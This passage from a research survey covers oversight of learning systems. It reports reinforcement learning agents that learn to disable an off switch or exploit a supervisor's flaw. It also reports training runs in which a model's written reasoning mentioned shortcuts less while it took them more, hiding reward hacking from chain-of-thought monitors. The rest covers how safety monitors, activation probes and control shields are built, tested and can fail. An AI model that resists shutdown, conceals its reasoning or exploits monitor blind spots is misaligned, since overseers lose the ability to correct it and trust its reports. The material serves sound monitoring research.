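Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents may be the best of the four, because their constant attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward function is wrong. The evolution strategy's agent does not reveal the flaw. This argument depends on somebody reading the record of overrides and repairing the reward function. Until then, the agents do no useful work, and only the supervisor prevents the exploit.

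### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, the agent walks to a goal past a square where, half the time, a supervisor permanently stops it. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal.

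A well-behaved agent would leave both the button and the whisky alone:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa was less steady than it appears in the table. Individual runs on the off-switch task moved back and forth between strategies, probably because that task used a fixed learning rate.

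Algorithms that learn to leave the off switch alone also learn to drink the whisky, because both tasks change the executed action and the algorithms treat the two changes alike. After the agent drinks the whisky, Q-learning records each random step under the action that the environment executed. It therefore treats these steps as bad moves that the agent could have avoided and doesn't attribute them to the whisky.

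The designer can sometimes avoid this by changing what the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent chose together with whatever happened next, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch task, the same change would teach the agent to press the button. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of override, whether the agent should learn about it. They face the same decision when a shield replaces an unsafe action and they must choose which action to store in the training data.

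A designer can treat an override as part of the world only if the override depends solely on the current state and action, because the next state in a Markov decision process can depend on nothing else. The overseer's decisions in the simulation experiment also depend on what the policy would do in another state, so this solution doesn't work there.

### Conditions behind the proofs

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach the policies described above, and that Empirical Sarsa does too if its equations have a solution. The proofs apply to *tabular* algorithms, which store a separate value for each state-action pair. A neural network that estimates these values generalises across similar states, so an override in one state may affect its behaviour in others. The experiments are also small, and Simulation-Oversight has only three states in which the agent acts.

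The proofs also require the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly during training. An agent normally meets this condition by sometimes choosing actions at random, but a monitor can prevent the chosen action from being executed. In Simulation-Oversight, the agent's random choices during training sometimes let it pass the supervisor's check, and it then experiences what exploiting earns in reality. A sound shield, however, never lets the toy car move two squares when only two are free, so Q-learning gets no evidence about the crash that would follow. The theorem that Q-learning finds the best policy for the unmonitored world therefore doesn't apply to an agent behind a strict shield, and it can't show that such an agent would be safe with the shield removed.

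Another gap is how policy-gradient methods respond to overrides. These methods raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards, and they include PPO, which several of the shield experiments used, and many methods for training language models. Langlois and Everitt tested an early one, REINFORCE, on a choice between options worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override rule that mostly executes options the policy gives a low probability. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option, but under the rule their average reward was only −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignore the rule. Its behaviour matches none of the three objectives, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work.

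### The training process can adapt when the trained policy cannot

Everitt and other researchers later turned the question of whether a different rule would lead to a different policy into a general test for agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

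In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is on the left with 90% probability reverses these numbers, and a mouse that knows about the change will try to go left.

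An ordinary causal graph has three variables here: the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each variable, for the rule that produces it. The rule for the position includes the chance of slipping, and the rule for the decision is the mouse's policy. An arrow from one rule to another means that changing the first would change the second. In this graph, arrows run from the position and cheese rules to the mouse's policy.

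Experimenters can find these arrows by changing one rule at a time while holding the others fixed. They can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

Developers could test a monitor in the same way, by training an agent under several override rules and comparing the resulting policies. In the off-switch task, such a test would find an arrow from the override rule to the policy for Empirical Sarsa and none for Q-learning. Developers can run the test without knowing the algorithm's equations, so it is useful for systems that Langlois and Everitt's proofs don't cover. However, it requires many training runs, and Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct graph only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond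 optimally to every change.

In these tests, the mouse can adapt to a change it learns about before settling on a policy, but not to one an experimenter makes afterwards in a single trial. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a reinforcement learning system usually counts as an agent only when considered together with its training process. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and no longer adapts to changes in how its actions affect the world.

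A monitor can change a network's policy if it is present during training, but not if it is attached afterwards. In practice, though, a policy with a memory, or a language model that reads about its monitor in a prompt, may adjust its behaviour without any change to its weights. Developers can also adapt the system to its monitor. Kenton and colleagues make this point with a thermostat, which would keep working the wrong way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, developers who keep whichever version of a network triggers the fewest alarms are adapting the system to the monitor, even if the learning algorithm does not.

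### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally optimised the chain of thought as well. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also applied to the model's reasoning.

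Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning that refer to shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

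A developer who monitored only the words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, although the solutions suggest that they became more common. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the features that suggest them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because those features are not a direct count of shortcuts.

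Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. The penalty on the text therefore probably caused the drop, although other differences between the two runs could also explain it. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

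Langlois and Everitt's theorems do not apply directly because the penalty never replaced an action, but the situation resembles their policy incentive. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model take fewer shortcuts or write about them less. The monitor checked the text, while the penalty changed the weights that produce both the text and the solutions. In this run, the model wrote about shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

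Accidents of this kind have happened at Anthropic as well as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several incidents. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research considers this directly harmful because it lowers confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. The 8% figure measures how much the reward function could see, not how much the models' reasoning changed as a result.

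### Bounds on what a reader of the reasoning detects

Google could count unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions themselves showed signs of them. When behaviour leaves no such signs, researchers can introduce a known cause of the behaviour and check whether a monitor finds it in the reasoning. For example, they might add a hint that points to a wrong answer, run the model with and without the hint, and ask a second model to judge from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.

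Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the monitor's overall detection rate from its *causal recall*, the share of hint-caused wrong answers that it detects. Nobody can observe this share directly, because the same run cannot happen both with and without the hint, but the results from runs with the hint and runs without it limit the range of possible values.

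Suppose a model gives the hinted wrong answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 24 of 100 without it. The monitor detects the hint's influence in 45 of the 60. At least 36 of those 60 answers must be due to the hint, because the model would have given the same answer only about 24 times without it. Taking 36 as the number:

- **At best,** the monitor's 45 detections include all 36 answers that the hint caused, and its causal recall is 100%.
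- **At worst,** they include all 24 of the other answers. That leaves 21 of the 36, so its causal recall is 58%.

If the hint caused more than 36 of the answers, the true figure still lies within this range. In general, let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, *D* the monitor's detection rate among hinted answers in the runs with the hint, and *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁. If *p*₁ > *p*₀, causal recall is at least (*D* + *R* − 1) / *R*, or zero if that is negative, and at most *D* / *R*, or 100% if that is greater.

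More runs make the estimates of *D* and *R* more accurate but don't close the gap between the bounds. Choosing a test where the model never gives the hinted answer on its own closes the gap, because *R* is then 1 and both bounds equal *D*. The proof assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the hint, with the same model, settings and monitor.

The upper bound is a measure that Melody Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025 for testing monitors of this kind, so scores on it describe the most favourable case. Guan and colleagues independently published equivalent bounds in a research note on October 20, 2026.

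Fu and colleagues used both bounds to judge whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained models to describe how a hint or other added information had affected their answers. One of their three methods was reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning a judge model found informative. Like the accident at Google, this puts training pressure on the text, but it rewards disclosure instead of penalising it. A model could learn to mention hints whether or not they affected its answer, so each score multiplies the bound on causal recall by the rate at which the monitor correctly raised no alarm when the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer.

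Both scores generally improved with all three methods, but they did not always move in the same direction. After one kind of training, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gained 12.45 points on the upper score for hints in logic problems and lost 6.22 on the lower one. These results don't show whether the monitor detected more or fewer of the answers caused by the hints.

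## A driving simulation in which a better controller weakened its monitor

Training a system can make its failures harder for a monitor to catch, even when the monitor plays no part in the training. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car and an emergency braking system. With more training, the neural network that drove the car caused fewer crashes on its own, but the unchanged braking system prevented a smaller share of them. One version of the network was safer than an earlier one when each drove alone, but more dangerous when the braking system was active.

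The experiment shows how developers can misjudge a monitor if they measure its quality once and reuse that figure every time they retrain the network, as they would like to.

### Five versions of one driver

The car drove in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator. A single network, trained by reinforcement learning, turned sensor data directly into driving commands. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training, here called versions 1 to 5.

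The monitor contained no machine learning. It measured distances with laser pulses (lidar), which the network did not use. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and braked if the remaining distance was too short.

Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The basic traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

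### Replaying each crash

The researchers first ran every scenario without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They recorded the network's commands, then replayed them with the monitor on. Because the simulator could repeat a run exactly, they could check whether the monitor would have prevented each crash.

During the replay, the monitor could raise alerts at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it braked needlessly before then, the car would reach the crash site later, and the hazard might not be there. The researchers chose two seconds to allow for detecting a hazard and braking from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. They counted any alert before those two seconds as a false alarm.

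### From coverage to the crash rate

The monitor's *coverage* is the number of crashes it prevents divided by the number the controller would cause alone. Suppose the controller alone would crash *N* times in *D* kilometres, and the monitor prevents *S* of those crashes. The vehicle then crashes *N* − *S* times, and its crash rate is

(*N* − *S*) / *D* = (*N* / *D*) × (1 − *S* / *N*).

In words, the vehicle's crash rate is the controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage). With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the results were:

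| Version | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.2040 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The share of crashes that the monitor missed rose from 25% for version 2 to 40% for version 5, which outweighed the improvement in the network (1.6 × 0.74 ≈ 1.18). The monitor would have needed to catch about 66% of version 5's crashes to make it as safe as the monitored version 2.

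The monitored car also crashed 4% to 14% more often with version 5 than with version 2 at the other three traffic levels. The monitor still helped every version, and the car with version 5 was safer than the car with version 1 at every traffic level.

A developer who measured coverage with version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

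### Why coverage fell

The monitor's coverage fell because coverage is an average over all the controller's failures, and training changed which failures the controller made. Unlike the shielded agents described earlier, the controller trained without its monitor, so it could not have learned to depend on the monitor or evade it.

Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stopped cars but only 30% of crashes into pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The table compares an old controller with two possible updates, in crashes per 10,000 km:

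| | Old | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped cars, controller alone | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden pedestrians, controller alone | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| All crashes, controller alone | 120 | 40 | 60 |
| Missed by the monitor | 9 + 21 = 30 | 1 + 21 = 22 | 1 + 35 = 36 |
| Coverage | 75% | 45% | 40% |

The monitor handles each kind of hazard exactly as well as before. Update A only removes failures, mostly ones the monitor would have caught, so coverage drops sharply even though the vehicle becomes safer. Update B also removes most of the failures that are easy to catch, but it adds some that are hard to catch, and the vehicle becomes more dangerous.

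Version 5 resembles update B. With the number of vehicles doubled, the monitor would have missed about 173 of the 690 crashes that version 2 caused per 1,000 km, and 204 of version 5's 510. The increase in missed crashes would not have happened if training had only removed failures. Version 5 also drove further before crashing, so it may have met situations that version 2 never reached. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by kind, so their results don't show which situations were responsible.

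Popov and Strigini set out the theory behind this before the experiment, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010). They analysed programs paired with a checker that looks for wrong outputs. In one example, a program calculates sines and the checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1. If a faulty version returns 1.3, the checker catches it. If a programmer fixes that fault but introduces another that returns 0.5 where the answer is 0.9, the checker misses the error. Its coverage could be anything from 0 to 100% depending on the program, so a checker has no definite coverage on its own.

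Measuring coverage separately for each kind of situation doesn't solve the problem if testers average the results, weighted by how common each situation is. In the example above, if the two kinds of hazard are equally common, the average coverage is 60%. That average would predict 48 crashes for the old controller and 24 for update B, but the true numbers are 30 and 36. Popov and Strigini show that the error equals the covariance between how often the controller fails in a situation and how well the checker covers that situation. Since the covariance can be positive or negative, the estimate isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

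They also identify which updates are certain to help. These updates correct some failures without causing any in cases that the old version handled correctly. Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in many situations at once, so developers can rarely be sure that an update meets this condition.

One response is to make the monitor as different as possible from the system it watches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring methods be decorrelated from training methods, because a monitor is mainly meant to catch the failures that training did not remove. The braking system already followed this advice, with its own sensor and no learning, and its coverage still fell. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is hard for both a camera and a lidar to see, so a network and a monitor can fail in the same situation even if they share no parts.

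### What the experiment can establish

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. Their simulated car was unrealistically dangerous. Even the best version, driving without the monitor in the lightest traffic, crashed about once every 3.4 km. All five versions came from the same network, so nobody knows how often another training run would produce the same pattern.

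There is also some statistical uncertainty, because each crash rate in the table is based on at most 600 crashes. By a rough calculation, this is enough to rule out chance as the cause of the drop in coverage from 75% to 60%. But the measured crash rates of two equally safe vehicles could differ by 18% or more in about one such test out of ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for the increase because it appeared at all four traffic levels.

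Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) presented an earlier version of the experiment in a talk also called *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. In that experiment, unlike the later one, coverage hardly changed, from 75% with the first version of the controller to 74% with the fifth. They described the monitor as moving closer to random guessing because a score that combines missed crashes with false alarms fell from 0.68 to 0.28. Much of that fall probably came from crashes becoming rarer, since the score had already dropped to 0.34 with the second version, even though coverage rose and the rate of false alarms stayed the same.

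The 2022 design also made it impossible for the monitor to cause a crash, since it could brake only when a crash was already coming. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the scenarios with extra vehicles, the share of time steps with a false alarm rose from 0.4% in version 1 to 0.8% in version 5. At ten steps per second, the higher rate means one false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds, so a monitor free to brake on any alarm would have greatly disrupted traffic.

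### A monitor that held back a better driver

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another way that an improved target can conflict with an unchanged monitor. Their target was LMDrive, a language model that drives a simulated car using camera and lidar data and short written instructions. It normally receives commands, such as "turn left", separately from warnings, such as "watch out for pedestrians". Li and colleagues rewrote the text to include distances and speeds and to connect each hazard to the manoeuvre. The new text might tell the model to turn left but yield to a pedestrian crossing five metres away.

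The monitor followed the Simplex design. It handed control to a rule-based driver if the planned path did not match a turn command, or if the car applied the throttle for 1.5 seconds and hardly moved. It also limited every steering command to 80% of the full range and every throttle command to 90%.

The researchers measured a driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. They averaged it over 16 routes in eight simulated towns, with five repetitions. For a fine-tuned version of LMDrive, the results were:

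| Instructions | Score without monitor | Score with monitor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.49 | 33.17 | +0.68 |
| Rewritten | 40.45 | 35.74 | −4.71 |

The rewritten text was worth 7.96 points without the monitor and only 2.57 with it.

The monitor never handed over control in any of the 96 logged route runs, so it could have affected the driving only through its limits on steering and throttle. According to Li and colleagues, the model steered gently with the original text and rarely reached the steering limit, but with the rewritten text it had information about hazards earlier and steered around them more sharply. The limit cut these manoeuvres short, which could leave the car worse off than if it had not swerved at all.

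This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not run the same monitor with the limits removed. The 95% confidence intervals for 40.45 and 35.74 overlap slightly, and a change of +0.68 is well within random variation. The monitor probably harmed the improved system, but its effect on the original one is unclear.

Li and colleagues also tested a monitor that braked whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at the current speeds. The score with the original text fell from 32.49 to 22.02, because false alarms kept stopping the car until it ran out of time. Terrosi and colleagues' replay method could not have detected this kind of harm.

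The lidar monitor let more of the bad driving through, so in the terms used for security monitors it fell further short of soundness. The fixed limits seem to have blocked some of the good driving, which is a failure of transparency. Replaying crashes reveals failures that a monitor misses, but to find good actions that it blocks, developers have to compare the commands the target proposed with the ones the car executed. Li and colleagues' log of handovers was empty even though the limits applied at every step. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning, recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately.

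*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that would expose both problems. *Safety gain* is the improvement in safety due to the monitor, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the performance lost. With twice as many vehicles, the lidar monitor's safety gain fell from 0.52 prevented crashes per km with version 2 to 0.31 with version 5. The residual hazard also rose, from 0.17 to 0.20 crashes per km, so the gain did not shrink simply because the controller needed less help. The points that the rewritten instructions lost under the fixed limits would count at least partly as an availability cost.

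### Why separate tests are tempting

Testing the controller and the monitor separately seems to save a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle crashes less than once per million kilometres, a developer would have to drive it about three million kilometres without a crash. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone requires infeasible distances.

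The developer could instead split the problem in two:

1. Drive 30,000 km without a dangerous error, which shows that the controller makes fewer than one per 10,000 km.
2. Simulate 300 dangerous errors and have the monitor handle all of them, which shows that it misses fewer than one in 100.

Multiplying the two rates gives less than one crash per million kilometres, with slightly lower confidence than testing the whole vehicle directly but only a hundredth of the driving. This works only if the 300 simulated errors are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the controller's real errors. An update to the controller can change those proportions. At one error per 10,000 km, the updated controller would have to drive three million kilometres to make 300 real errors, as much as in the direct test.

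Developers can produce errors faster by introducing faults on purpose. Popov and Strigini consider this sound when the artificial faults closely resemble the real ones, as when engineers expose a computer to a stronger dose of the radiation it will receive in use. They see no assurance that artificial design faults resemble real ones. The aircraft taxiing network trained only on morning images had an artificial design fault, and a monitor that handles its errors may do worse with the rarer errors of a well-trained network.

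### Monitors whose coverage does not depend on the target

A monitor that prevents every dangerous failure avoids this problem, because 1 − coverage is then zero for any controller. The proved control envelope for the highway driver is meant to prevent every such failure.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, base a safety argument on the probability that a very simple second system is perfect. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a monitor has no faults. In the worst case, a faulty monitor would miss every impending crash, so the vehicle's expected crash rate is at most 1% of the controller's. This bound doesn't rely on an estimate of the monitor's coverage, so it still holds if the mix of failures changes. But the monitor must be simple enough for perfection to be believable, which rules out a lidar system known to miss a quarter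 of crashes.

Even a monitor that has been proved correct can go out of date if the vehicle changes. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated vehicle that steers around ten obstacles while constrained by a shield. The shield calculates the braking distance from the vehicle's mass, speed and braking force. If worn brakes supply only a quarter of the force used in this calculation, the true braking distance is four times the calculated one, and the shield will let the vehicle get much too close to an obstacle.

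When Stolz and colleagues changed the vehicle but not the shield, collisions occurred mainly with weaker brakes or a higher mass. Updating the shield's figures, without retraining the controller, eliminated the collisions at every setting they tried. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

### The cost of testing them together

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that when a monitor has imperfect coverage, developers must retest the whole system each time the learned component changes. In their study, this took 4,800 runs per version, with each scenario run once with the monitor and once without it. That was enough because the car crashed every few kilometres. A mature vehicle would need far more runs to produce as many crashes.

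*Who Improves the Robot?* recommends checking even more after an update, including how the system processes its observations and whether the fallback controller can still recover from the states it receives. An update can also change the features that some monitors read from the target's own network, so developers have to recalibrate those monitors with data from the updated system. The survey also warns that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety.

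Old test results might reduce the amount of new testing needed, but they lose much of their value. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) cautions that after a software update, earlier real or simulated miles may no longer indicate how safe a vehicle is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate the value of such evidence when the same vehicle moves to new conditions, such as from winter to summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. A thousand earlier scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 new ones. Collecting more of the old evidence would add little, because the assessor would still doubt whether the conditions are comparable.

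Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Anyone applying their method to an updated vehicle would need a reason to believe that it is no worse than the old one. Evidence that the controller has improved would not be enough, since version 5 drove better than version 2 but made the monitored car less safe.

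## Safety rules applied to a language model's internal activations

Unlike the lidar monitor in the driving simulation, monitors for language models increasingly read the internal activations of the network they watch, partly because the model computes these anyway and reading them adds little computation. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that applies written rules to these activations. For example, one rule can stop a model when it makes threats in a conversation about tax, while other rules let it write threats in a play or answer questions about tax.

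### Detecting elements of behaviour

GAVEL's rules combine small named pieces of behaviour, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call *cognitive elements*. They defined 23. Some are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Others are things the model does, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. The rest are tasks, such as creating content, and topics, such as taxation.

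The detector learns to recognise them as follows:

1. For each element, another language model writes about 300 short examples. One for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The model that GAVEL will monitor revises each example, with an instruction to think about the element while doing so. This gives a clearer signal than simply feeding it the examples.
3. GAVEL records the activations for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates. It reads the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.
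4. A small separate network learns to estimate, from these activations, the probability that each element is present.

Each training example contains only one element, but the detector can find several at once. More than half of the harmful conversations it detected had tokens with two or more elements. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the model's 31.8 milliseconds.

### Building a rule

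Suppose a company wants to stop its model from running a phone scam in which a fake tax official threatens the victim. Two elements describe this scam, and the rule is

stop if *threaten* AND *taxation*.

| Conversation | Threaten | Taxation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about the penalty for filing late | No | Yes | Continue |
| The model writes a villain's speech for a play | Yes | No | Continue |
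| The model poses as an official and demands payment today on pain of arrest | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| The model writes the villain's speech, then helps the same user with a tax return | Yes | Yes | Stop (false alarm) |

The false alarm in the last row occurs because GAVEL counts an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments, this window usually covered the whole conversation. A shorter window would prevent the false alarm but could cause GAVEL to miss a scam that develops slowly.

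Rules can also use OR and NOT. The phishing rule is met when the model is creating content and at least one of three elements is present: telling someone to click or enter something, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. Engineers can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the detector can already detect the elements in the new rule.

A triggered rule can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, so their results don't show how well these actions work.

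### Rules compared with a single classifier

The main test covered nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, with 100 harmful conversations of each kind and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier that learned each kind of misuse directly from activations, without dividing it into separate elements.

The table includes *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

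| | Single classifier | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, average of nine kinds | 7% | Under 1% |
| False alarms, phishing | 35% | 0% |
| AUROC, phishing | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, election propaganda | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, romance scams | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The difference in false alarm rates for phishing is partly due to the single classifier's more sensitive setting. Judging from its other scores, it caught about 99% of the phishing conversations, compared with about 95% for GAVEL. But GAVEL also had a higher AUROC, which does not depend on that setting, for phishing and election propaganda. The rules brought no improvement for romance scams. Rozenfeld and colleagues think that a classifier trained on whole misuse conversations learns irrelevant patterns.

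GAVEL did worse on general conversations, raising false alarms on 8.8% of those from the UltraChat collection but only 0.8% of those from another. The same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the training examples and the main test conversations, so the near-zero false alarm rates in the main test may not carry over to real users.

### Training a linear probe

The probes that companies use in their products are often simpler than GAVEL's detector. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum *z* into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

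The two-neuron layer from the first section has activations 3 and 1. If the probe's weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and *b* is −2, then *z* = 1.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.6, and the probe estimates a 65% chance of harm. If this example is labeled harmless, training lowers each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation it multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.41 and 0.74, *b* becomes −2.06, and the estimate for the same example falls to 47%. Training repeats this process over thousands of examples and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged.

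Training a probe is difficult when each label applies to a whole conversation but the probe must score every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two conversations that open with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening. They therefore give more weight to errors at tokens where the probe's score is already high, so the opening has little effect on training. They also average the scores over 16 tokens to prevent a single high score from triggering an alarm.

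Another solution is to label smaller pieces. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, labelled each request, action or explanation separately. Their probe is a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. They compared it with a large language model that read the text, setting each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and the language model detected 72.7%.

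### Choosing the threshold

A probe produces a score, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. If harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
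|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 (95%) | 49,995 (5%) | 0.2% |
| Medium | 90 (90%) | 9,999 (1%) | 0.9% |
| High | 60 (60%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5.7% |

GAVEL's rate on UltraChat would produce about 88,000 false alarms here.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose a threshold by giving each kind of error a weight. A one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a one-point rise in the share of attacks missed. In the example above, each missed attack still counts about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm, because one point is about 10,000 false alarms but only one missed attack.

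Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by sending alarms to a second classifier that is slower but more accurate. Suppose the second classifier receives the 90 harmful and 9,999 harmless conversations flagged at the medium threshold, and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones. The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes.

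### Probes in deployed products

Google DeepMind and Anthropic published accounts of this two-stage design in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The main problem was very long prompts. If ten tokens out of a million have a score of 10 and the rest have a score of 0, the average is 0.0001, and the attack disappears. Taking the highest score instead gives a harmless prompt a million chances to trigger an alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest. The probes in this table also differ in other ways, but the results follow the same pattern:

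| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest individual scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

When the probe passed the most uncertain 8% of cases to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide, though. The selected probe also missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

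At Anthropic, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Combining the probe with the classifier worked well because their errors overlapped less than those of two such classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation.

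That system concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to detect cyber misuse while Claude generates a response, and that the company could block traffic it identified as malicious.

### Prediction and causal use

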